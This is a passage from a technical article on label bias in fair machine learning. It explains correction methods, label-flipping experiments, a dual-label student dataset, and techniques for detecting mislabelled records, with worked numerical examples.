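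*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* also gives a formula for the true disparity that remains after a model satisfies equalized odds on noisy labels. Its derivation assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the true label. This is unlikely if the model has learned anything about the true labels. In the example with 30 percent errors, the assumption implies that the classifier accepts 55 percent of b's true positives, when it actually accepts 80 percent.

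The paper's main remedy is to change the loss for each training example using the group's error rates. With f and h again standing for the shares of true positives and true negatives that have wrong labels, a recorded positive has the loss

[(1 − h) × loss if positive − f × loss if negative] / (1 − f − h)

and the formula for a recorded negative is the mirror image. Averaged over the labelling errors, this equals the loss on the true label.

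With f = 0.2 and h = 0, each recorded positive counts as 1.25 positives and minus 0.25 negatives. If 40 of 100 people have positive labels, they count as 50 positives and cancel 10 of the 60 negatives, which leaves 50 of each. The same calculation turns a recorded rate of 72 percent into 90 percent, so the method avoids the distortion that a single multiplier causes. But the company has to know f and h for each group. If it used f = 0.2 when the gap was real, it would introduce a new bias.

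### Calibration to a biased label

In the opening example, the model that uses group membership gives accurate scores if the labels are correct. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, analyse such models when the labels are incorrect. They study *group sufficiency*, which requires that people with the same score are positive equally often in every group. This is slightly weaker than calibration within groups, which also requires that rate to match the score.

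Suppose that among people with a given score, a share q have positive recorded labels in both groups. If the errors depend only on the true label and the group, the share who are truly positive is

(q − h) / (1 − f − h)

When there is label bias, the error rates f and h differ between groups, so the same recorded rate q usually corresponds to different true rates. If group a's labels are correct and the managers missed a fifth of group b's positives, a recorded rate of 40 percent means a true rate of 40 percent in a and 50 percent in b. A lender that set its cutoff at that score would hold group b to a higher standard than group a, although the recorded repayment rates would match.

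A model could be an exception, and equally accurate for both groups, if all its scores fell where the label errors cancel, but a useful model needs a range of scores. For example, if 30 percent of b's positives and 30 percent of its negatives are mislabeled, a recorded rate of 50 percent means a true rate of 50 percent in both groups. At a recorded rate of 62 percent, the true rate in b is 80 percent.

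Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ordinary training tends to produce group sufficiency on the recorded labels. A developer may therefore see a model pass this test at once and be reassured. A model can also fail the test on the recorded labels but pass it on the true ones. If the gap in the opening example is bias, the model that ignores group does this, because its score of 0.45 corresponds to a true rate of 50 percent in both groups.

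Zhang and colleagues correct for biased labels by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty estimates how much group membership reveals about the true label once the score is known, and they prove that reducing this quantity to zero produces group sufficiency. They estimate it from the recorded labels and each group's labelling error rates, so their method needs the same outside information as the corrected loss. The estimate also becomes biased if labellers make more mistakes about some kinds of people within a group than about others.

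### Features stripped of group information

Instead of choosing among these methods, a developer might try to remove group information from the features before training. *Fair representation learning* converts each person's features into new ones that reveal as little as possible about the person's group but still predict the outcome. Any model built on the new features should then be fair without further work.

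*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers new features whose distribution is exactly the same in both groups overall, among people with positive labels, and among people with negative labels. It proves that if base rates differ between the groups, such features contain no information about the outcome.

A single yes-or-no feature is enough to show why. Suppose half of group a and 40 percent of group b are positive, and the feature is present in 70 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives, whichever group they belong to. It is then present in 45 percent of a (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20) and 40 percent of b (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20). In general, the gap between the groups is

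(difference in base rates) × (rate among positives − rate among negatives)

which here is 0.10 × 50 = 5 points. The base rates are fixed, so the gap can disappear only if the feature is equally common among positives and negatives. It then predicts nothing.

Nearly fair features can still be useful. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola measure unfairness as the gap between groups in overall acceptance rates plus the larger of the gaps among positives and among negatives. They prove that this total is at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the model's predictive signal, which is its acceptance rate among positives minus its rate among negatives. A signal of 50 points therefore requires at least 5 points of unfairness when base rates differ by 10 points, but only 1 point when they differ by 2. A rule whose acceptance rates among positives and among negatives are each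 the same in both groups reaches this minimum.

Their paper is named after a broader theorem that no finite list of group criteria can certify a model as fair. If the groups' features have different distributions, a model that passes every test on the list will still differ between the groups on some other comparison. The theorem treats any difference between the groups as possible unfairness, so someone who thinks only a few comparisons matter for a decision can accept it and still be satisfied with a short list. Neither theorem covers individual fairness.

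The result on features applies to whichever labels the developer uses, and biased labels can create a conflict that doesn't exist with the true labels. In the example based on Blum and Stangl's model, both groups have a true base rate of 50 percent. A feature that records whether a person is above the best classifier's cutoff is equally common in both groups, among true positives and among true negatives, so it meets the strict requirements and is still informative.

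The recorded base rates are 50 percent for a and 30 percent for b, and the same feature now fails because 20 percent of a's recorded negatives have it, compared with 37 percent of b's. If the developer keeps removing information until the features pass, the theorem implies that they no longer predict the recorded labels. In this example they no longer predict the true labels either, because b's recorded positives have the same features on average as its true positives. The developer would have discarded a fair and useful feature because the managers had mislabelled 20 people.

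## Tests where the true label is known, and methods for finding wrong labels

The recovery theorems assume that labellers make mistakes in a simple pattern, such as when they miss the same share of suitable people whatever those people's features. To see what biased labels do in real datasets, researchers need a true label to compare with the biased one. Some start from labels they treat as correct and deliberately change some of them. Others ask people to judge cases whose outcome is already known.

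### Flipping labels on purpose

Ceccon and colleagues changed 0, 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data of seven datasets. They left the test data unchanged and treated its labels as true. In a separate experiment, they kept the labels intact but removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. None of the models received group membership as a feature.

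The table shows the *true positive rate*, the percentage of people with a positive test label whom the model accepted. NIH contains chest X-rays, Fitzpatrick17k photographs of skin conditions, and Folktables census records on employment.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No flips | 20% flipped | 100% flipped | Group left out | Other group, no flips | Other group, 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
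| Adult, women | 53 | 40 | 5 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| NIH, women | 44 | 40 | 3 | 39 | 46 | 52 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 61 | 53 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| German, aged 25 or under | 82 | 78 | 54 | 85 | 89 | 79 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 68 | 55 | 7 | 72 | 85 | 22 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 79 | 77 | 66 | 78 | 83 | 75 |

Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult did about as much damage as leaving out every woman. In the other five rows, leaving out the whole group changed that group's rate by at most 5 points, and sometimes raised it.

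Ceccon and colleagues also compared training on data that included a group with 20 percent of its positive labels flipped against training without that group. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in true positive rates in six of eight comparisons, and they conclude that excluding it can be preferable. But most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. For women in Adult, the difference was 1 point, with a standard deviation of 8. The results are better evidence that adding a badly labelled group brings little benefit than that it does harm. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion, and they recommend keeping scarce, well-labelled data for testing models.

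The damage spread to the other group in some datasets but not others, depending on how well the features revealed group membership. A model that guessed sex from the other features in Adult ranked a random man and a random woman correctly 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For race in COMPAS, the figure was 69 percent. When the features reveal the group, a model can learn to reject only that group; otherwise, it also rejects people in the other group who have similar features.

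Equal opportunity can therefore be a misleading measure of the damage. In COMPAS, when every "no reoffence" label of Black defendants was flipped, the model correctly classified only 7 percent of the Black defendants who had not reoffended and 22 percent of the white defendants who had not. The gap between the groups was 15 percentage points, slightly less than the 17 points without any flips. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, accepted nobody and so satisfied equal opportunity perfectly.

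These flips are simpler than real bias because they run in one direction and depend only on a person's group and true label. The "true" labels in COMPAS also come from police records. Such simplifications are common. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch observe in *Fault Lines* that research on wrong labels has mainly examined random errors.

### When more labels make the gap wider

Collecting more data is a common recommendation for making models fairer. Li and colleagues tested it with *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next. They compared five strategies, three of them designed to reduce gaps between groups. *Adaptive sampling*, for example, often draws new cases from whichever group the model currently predicts less accurately.

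For the Adult dataset, the researchers treated recorded income as a biased substitute for something like economic contribution. To simulate the true labels, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until women and men had the same positive rate. They then used each strategy to collect up to 200 recorded labels, starting from 10. With a strategy that weighs both fairness and uncertainty, accuracy measured against the recorded labels was higher for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as labels accumulated. Measured against the simulated true labels, however, accuracy was lower for women, and the gap widened.

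The base rates explain how the disadvantaged group can seem to change. About 11 percent of women in Adult have a positive recorded label. A model that predicts a negative label for every woman therefore matches 89 percent of women's recorded labels but only 69 percent of their simulated true labels. Adaptive sampling can then wrongly identify men as the disadvantaged group and use its labelling budget on more of them.

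The simulation probably overstates how much better labels would help. Because the researchers chose the women at random, no model can tell which low-income women are truly positive. About 22 percent of them are, so a negative prediction is the best guess for most. A model trained on the simulated true labels would accept women whose recorded chance of a high income was above about 36 percent, instead of 50 percent, and would still make many mistakes about the rest.

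The second experiment used real judgements of 1,471 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by about ten crowd workers. Li and colleagues used the label from the worker with the largest bias against African American English as each tweet's recorded label. They treated an earlier majority vote, by workers instructed to consider context, as the true label. More data again seemed to close the accuracy gap when accuracy was measured against the recorded labels, but widened it when accuracy was measured against the majority-vote labels. The same reversal appeared in the 2026 experiment on image segmentation.

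Li and colleagues describe their choice of workers as a worst case, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary crowd labels. The experiments also show that choosing between methods by their fairness on the recorded labels is risky. In both datasets, labelling the cases the model was least sure about looked fairest on those labels but was the least fair on the better ones.

### Students with a predicted result and a real one

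*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dual-label dataset whose biased labels come from people's actual judgements. Lenders and Calders started with records of the habits and exam results of 856 secondary school students, then asked other people to predict the results.

*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes the procedure. Each participant saw a page listing eight students' names, which revealed their sex, along with facts such as their study time and alcohol consumption. The participant ranked the students by expected performance and predicted a grade from 0 to 20 for each. Some participants first saw three invented examples, two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. Others first saw a graph suggesting that absences and other risk factors harmed boys more than girls. The rest saw nothing beforehand.

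In a smaller pilot study, participants judged the same profiles with the sex swapped. They gave some profiles lower grades when the profiles belonged to a boy. The priming therefore added to a bias that some participants already had.

Lenders turned the rankings into yes-or-no labels by marking the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as "fail" and the two highest as "pass". The middle four kept their real results, so half of the biased labels are correct by construction.

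| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Really passed | 361 (84%) | 346 (81%) |
| Labelled as passing | 324 (76%) | 248 (58%) |
| Passed but labelled as failing | 54 (15% of those who passed) | 105 (30%) |
| Failed but labelled as passing | 17 (25% of those who failed) | 7 (9%) |

The real gap was 3.5 percentage points, but the gap in the labels was 18 points. Unlike in most simulations, the errors run in both directions, and they depend on the students' habits. Among students who studied less than two hours, participants' rankings wrongly marked 36 percent of the boys and 32 percent of the girls as failures. Among students with very high alcohol consumption, the figures were 34 percent for boys and 37 percent for girls. But boys were far more common in both groups.

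Much of the bias against boys thus came from stereotypes about habits rather than from different treatment of similar students. This part is label bias with little or no conditional label gap. Some difference in treatment did remain among students who studied for two hours or more. In this group, the rankings wrongly failed 16 percent of boys and 8 percent of girls.

Lenders treats the exam results as fair because every student could take the exam, but acknowledges that some may have had private lessons. The results are true labels for who passed, but they don't show who would have passed with equal support.

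### Does fairness still cost accuracy?

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the student data to test whether making a model fairer makes it less accurate, as researchers often find. They trained neural networks on the biased labels using a range of fairness methods, then compared the same predictions with both the biased labels and the real results. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the real results. The ranking of methods also changed, and those with the best trade-off on the biased labels tended to do worse on the real results.

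The base rates make this plausible. A model with equal acceptance rates must have an error rate of at least half the gap in base rates, so here it can be at most 91 percent accurate on the biased labels but up to 98 percent accurate on the real results. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy from equal acceptance rates therefore comes from disagreeing with biased labels.

The student data also make the improvement unusually easy to achieve. A model that passes everyone passes boys and girls at the same rate and is 83 percent accurate on the real results. Even among boys with a failing label, 58 percent had actually passed, so accepting more of them at random will usually raise accuracy, while closing the gap by rejecting girls will usually lower it. Where only a small minority is truly positive, accepting more people could reduce accuracy.

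Lenders's results are less encouraging. That benchmark included *massaging*, which changes labels before training. It ranks people by a model's score, then promotes the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group to positive and demotes the lowest-ranked positives in the other group until both groups have the same rate of positive labels. Massaging seemed to balance accuracy and fairness well when tested on the biased labels. When tested on the real results, it reduced the gap between boys and girls but often chose the wrong students, which Lenders calls "window dressing".

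The counts in the table show why. To equalise the rates, massaging has to promote 38 boys and demote 38 girls. Only 17 girls had an undeserved passing label, so at least 21 of the 38 demotions make a correct label wrong. The method assumes that the groups' true base rates are equal, which is nearly right here, but it also assumes that labellers favoured one group as much as they harmed the other.

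It is unclear how much massaging reduced accuracy. Lenders writes that it lowered accuracy on the real results, but also that the model without any fairness method performed worst on both accuracy and fairness. The dataset is also small, with 856 students. If a method predicts each student once and is right 80 percent of the time, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

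A trade-off between fairness and performance can remain when the labels are accurate. Defrance and colleagues also tested the methods on American census records, which they regard as free of label bias. Performance generally fell as they required smaller gaps between groups, but the size of the loss varied greatly between methods. When predicting who had public health insurance, a model without a fairness method ranked a random person who had it above a random person who didn't 81 percent of the time. One fairness method reduced this to 63 percent, while another met most of the targets for smaller gaps with no loss.

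### Training with an explicit model of the bias

The system of Adriaensen and colleagues models the labellers' mistakes during training, unlike fairness methods that equalise rates. A neural network estimates p, a person's chance of a positive true label. A short program then converts p into the chance of a positive recorded label, using the labellers' error rates for people whose true label is positive and for those whose true label is negative. For boys, these rates are 0.30 and 0.09. If the network gives a boy an 80 percent chance of having passed, the program converts this to a 58 percent chance of a passing label (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.09). Training adjusts the network until the converted predictions fit the recorded labels. Afterwards, the company drops the conversion and uses p.

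On the student data, this method achieved a higher F1 score on the real results than both massaging and a method that sets separate cutoffs for each group. It also came close to the real difference in pass rates. When scored against the biased labels, the other methods wrongly appeared better. The experiment didn't test whether a company could discover the bias, because the researchers supplied the error rates.

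In simulations with a true flip rate of 30 percent, the method worked best when the researchers supplied exactly that rate, but slightly wrong rates did little harm. On the student data, the method even did better when they assumed, falsely, that no failing student had received a passing label. They suggest that the estimates of how often this error occurred were poor because only 67 girls and 82 boys had really failed.

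They also tested the method on CelebA, using corrected labels for whether each celebrity's mouth was slightly open. Mistakes in the original labels were related to whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry photograph. Accounting for all three worked much better than accounting for any one, and achieved part of the improvement that came from training on corrected labels. A company that models only the bias related to sex may similarly miss mistakes related to other characteristics.

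### Comparing people with their nearest neighbours

When no true labels are available, one way to look for wrong ones is to compare people with similar features. *Situation testing* began as a method in social science, in which two nearly identical people from different groups apply for the same thing. In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned it into an algorithm for existing records:

1. Choose a person in the disadvantaged group with a negative label.
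2. Find the k most similar people in the same group and the k most similar in the other group.
3. Subtract the share of positive labels among the first set from the share among the second.
4. Flag the person if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose 7 of a rejected woman's 10 nearest male neighbours have positive labels, compared with 3 of her 10 nearest female neighbours. The difference is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag her.

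The result depends on how distance is measured. Luong and colleagues gave every relevant feature equal weight. Lenders learns the weights from the data so that, within each group, people with the same label are closer together and people with different labels are further apart. A feature such as height, which may predict the label only because it differs between men and women, then gets a weight of zero, at least with unlimited data. In the Adult dataset, the ten nearest neighbours of a 44-year-old with a doctorate and a government job all had government jobs when the weights were equal, but only six had doctorates. With the learned weights, all ten had doctorates and four worked for the government.

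Lenders also drops the comparison with the person's own group, which can cause false alarms. If an employer accepts 80 percent of men and 80 percent of equally capable women, most male neighbours of the rejected women will have been accepted, although women as a group were treated the same as men. To limit such errors, Lenders computes the same score for rejected men and sets the threshold above nearly all of their scores.

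Situation testing assumes that biased labelling caused any gap between neighbours and that the other group's labels are right, so it can flag people whose labels are correct. In the earlier example of chance error, comparing neighbours who scored 70 on the test would show an 18-point difference even though every label is correct. A missing attribute or a real difference between groups could produce the same result. Lenders therefore presents the method as a way to find cases for a person to examine, not as proof of discrimination.

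Situation testing can also miss wrong labels. Among the students with very high alcohol consumption, the rankings had wrongly failed boys and girls at similar rates, so a boy's most similar female classmates would often have wrong labels too. Still, relabelling students by situation testing before training gave satisfactory results in Lenders's benchmark when the final model was a logistic regression.

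### Making similar people's labels agree

The *consistency score*, which Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, compares every person with their neighbours without considering group:

1 − (1/n) × Σ |label of person i − average label of i's k nearest neighbours|

A score of 1 means that everyone has the same label as their neighbours. In a sample of 100 people from each group, all with identical features, 50 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b might have positive labels. If each person's neighbours are a typical mixture of the 200, the score is about 0.505. It would be the same if managers had approved 45 percent of both groups. The score measures how much labels vary among similar people, and that variation may have nothing to do with group.

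*iFlipper*, an algorithm that Hantian Zhang, Ki Hyun Tae and colleagues published in 2023, changes labels to make similar people agree. It looks for the smallest number of changes that keeps the total disagreement below a limit m:

Σ Wᵢⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| ≤ m

where Wᵢⱼ is larger the more similar two people are. An exact solution is impractical for large datasets, so the algorithm solves an easier problem in which labels can be fractions and then rounds the result.

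The 200 identical people have 90 positive and 110 negative labels. If m is zero, the solution with the fewest changes is to make every label negative. If the managers wrongly rejected some members of group b, iFlipper would then extend their mistakes to everyone else. A larger m requires fewer changes, but nothing in the algorithm favors correcting group b's labels.

Both methods assume that the features contain everything relevant to the label, so people with similar features should have the same label. They suit a collection of photographs better than a file with a few columns about each job applicant, where similar applicants may have different labels because of an interview that the file doesn't record.

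### Looking for labels that a model considers unlikely

A label may also be suspicious because a model trained on the rest of the data predicts the opposite. *Decoupled confident learning*, which Yunyi Li, Maria De-Arteaga and Maytal Saar-Tsechansky proposed in 2023, makes this comparison within each group. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Train a separate model for each group, and predict each person's label with a model that did not see it.
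2. Average the predicted chance of "positive" among people in the group with positive labels, and do the same for "negative" among those with negative labels.
3. Flag a negative label if the person's predicted chance of "positive" is above the first average, and a positive label if the chance of "negative" is above the second.
4. Remove the flagged cases and train the final model on the rest.

Separate averages matter because biased labels lower all the predicted chances of a positive label in the disadvantaged group. In the example based on Blum and Stangl's model, managers wrongly gave negative labels to 40 percent of group b's positives. Of the 50 people above the best classifier's cutoff, 24 had positive labels, so each has a predicted chance of 0.48. Of the 50 below it, 6 did, so each has a predicted chance of 0.12. The average among people with positive labels is 0.41. Anyone above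 the cutoff with a negative label is therefore flagged, because 0.48 is higher than this average, even though it is below one half.

The method flags the 26 negative labels above the cutoff and the 6 positive labels below it. Only 16 of these 32 labels are wrong. Removing all 32 people still leaves only positive labels above the cutoff and only negative labels below it, so a model trained on the remaining people learns the best classifier. The method therefore works well for preparing training data but poorly for identifying individual mistakes. If a company told all 32 people that their records contained an error, it would be wrong about half of them.

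In group a, where every label is correct, the same procedure flags 20 of the 100 labels, because the features don't predict the outcome perfectly. The procedure assumes that labels to which the model gives a low probability are wrong, and that labellers' mistakes aren't closely related to the features. If managers rejected everyone in b who had attended a particular school, a model for group b would learn to predict those rejections, and the procedure would flag none of them.

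Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure for a whole dataset instead of a list of people. They train a model on the recorded labels and check how often it ranks a positive above a negative. Their measure averages two differences:

- the success rate within group a, minus the success rate within group b;
- the success rate for positives from a against negatives from b, minus the rate for positives from b against negatives from a.

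The measure increased in nearly every dataset as more labels were deliberately flipped, though barely in COMPAS. In the Blum and Stangl example, it is about 0.19 if the model's score uses group membership. If the score ignores group, the two differences cancel and the measure is zero, even though managers missed just as many people. The measure would also be 0.19 if all the labels were correct and group b really had fewer positives. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell distorted data from accurate data on groups that differ, and they offer no threshold for how much bias is too much.

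*Influence functions* find the training labels that do most harm to a particular result. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. The aim is to estimate how removing one training case would change a model's loss on a separate validation set, without retraining the model each time. The approximate change is

(1/n) × gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where n is the number of training cases. The vector gᵢ describes how case i's loss changes as the model's parameters change, gᵥ does the same for the validation loss, and H records how sharply the training loss curves. If the result is negative, removing the case would improve the model on the validation set, so its label deserves a check. A company can also replace the validation loss with a measure of the gap between groups.

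This method makes no assumption about why a training label is wrong, but it relies on the validation labels being right. If they are the true labels in the example above, removing any of the 26 negative labels above b's cutoff would raise these people's score towards the true rate of 80 percent. The method rates all 26 as equally harmful because the people have the same features, although 10 of the labels are correct. If the same managers assigned the validation labels, 48 percent of the validation labels for such people are also positive, and the method finds almost nothing to correct.

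### Checking a sample and combining labellers

A small sample labeled by experts can supply the true labels that most of these methods lack. If an expert checked 100 boys and 100 girls chosen at random from the student data, the expected flip rates would be 30 and 15 percent. The 15-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the sample could suggest bias but not measure it well. Only about 19 of the boys and 16 of the girls would have really failed, so estimates of mistakes in the other direction would be much less certain.

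Checking only people with negative labels finds more mistakes for the same effort, but the results are easy to misread. Of the students labelled as failing, 58 percent of boys and 52 percent of girls had really passed. Labellers missed twice as large a share of passing boys as of passing girls, but these percentages are close because many more boys were labelled as failing. To calculate the share missed in each group, an auditor has to multiply the group's percentage by its number of failing labels, then divide by the number of its students who really passed.

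This comparison works without an assumption about the cause of the gap, as long as the experts judge the right quality and don't share the labellers' bias. Experts who receive the same few facts about each student as the labellers did may apply the same stereotypes. The exam results in the student data don't have this weakness, because they came from the students' performance rather than a second opinion.

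Combining several labels per case is cheaper than hiring experts, but it helps only if most labellers are right about most cases. If five crowd workers judge each case independently and each misses 20 percent of group b's positives, a majority vote misses about 6 percent. If each worker misses 60 percent, the majority vote misses about 68 percent, so voting makes the bias worse.

More elaborate methods estimate each worker's reliability from agreement with the others and give reliable workers more weight. But when four of five workers share a prejudice, the fifth disagrees with the others most often and looks unreliable. Including a few cases from both groups with known answers would show which workers are making the mistakes.

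Most of these checks require a record of each person's group, and Defrance and colleagues note that collecting this is often infeasible and may raise privacy concerns. An auditor can guess the group from names or other features, but wrong guesses mix the groups and hide part of the gap. If two groups are the same size and 10 percent of each is assigned to the wrong one at random, a 20-point gap in labels would appear as 16 points.
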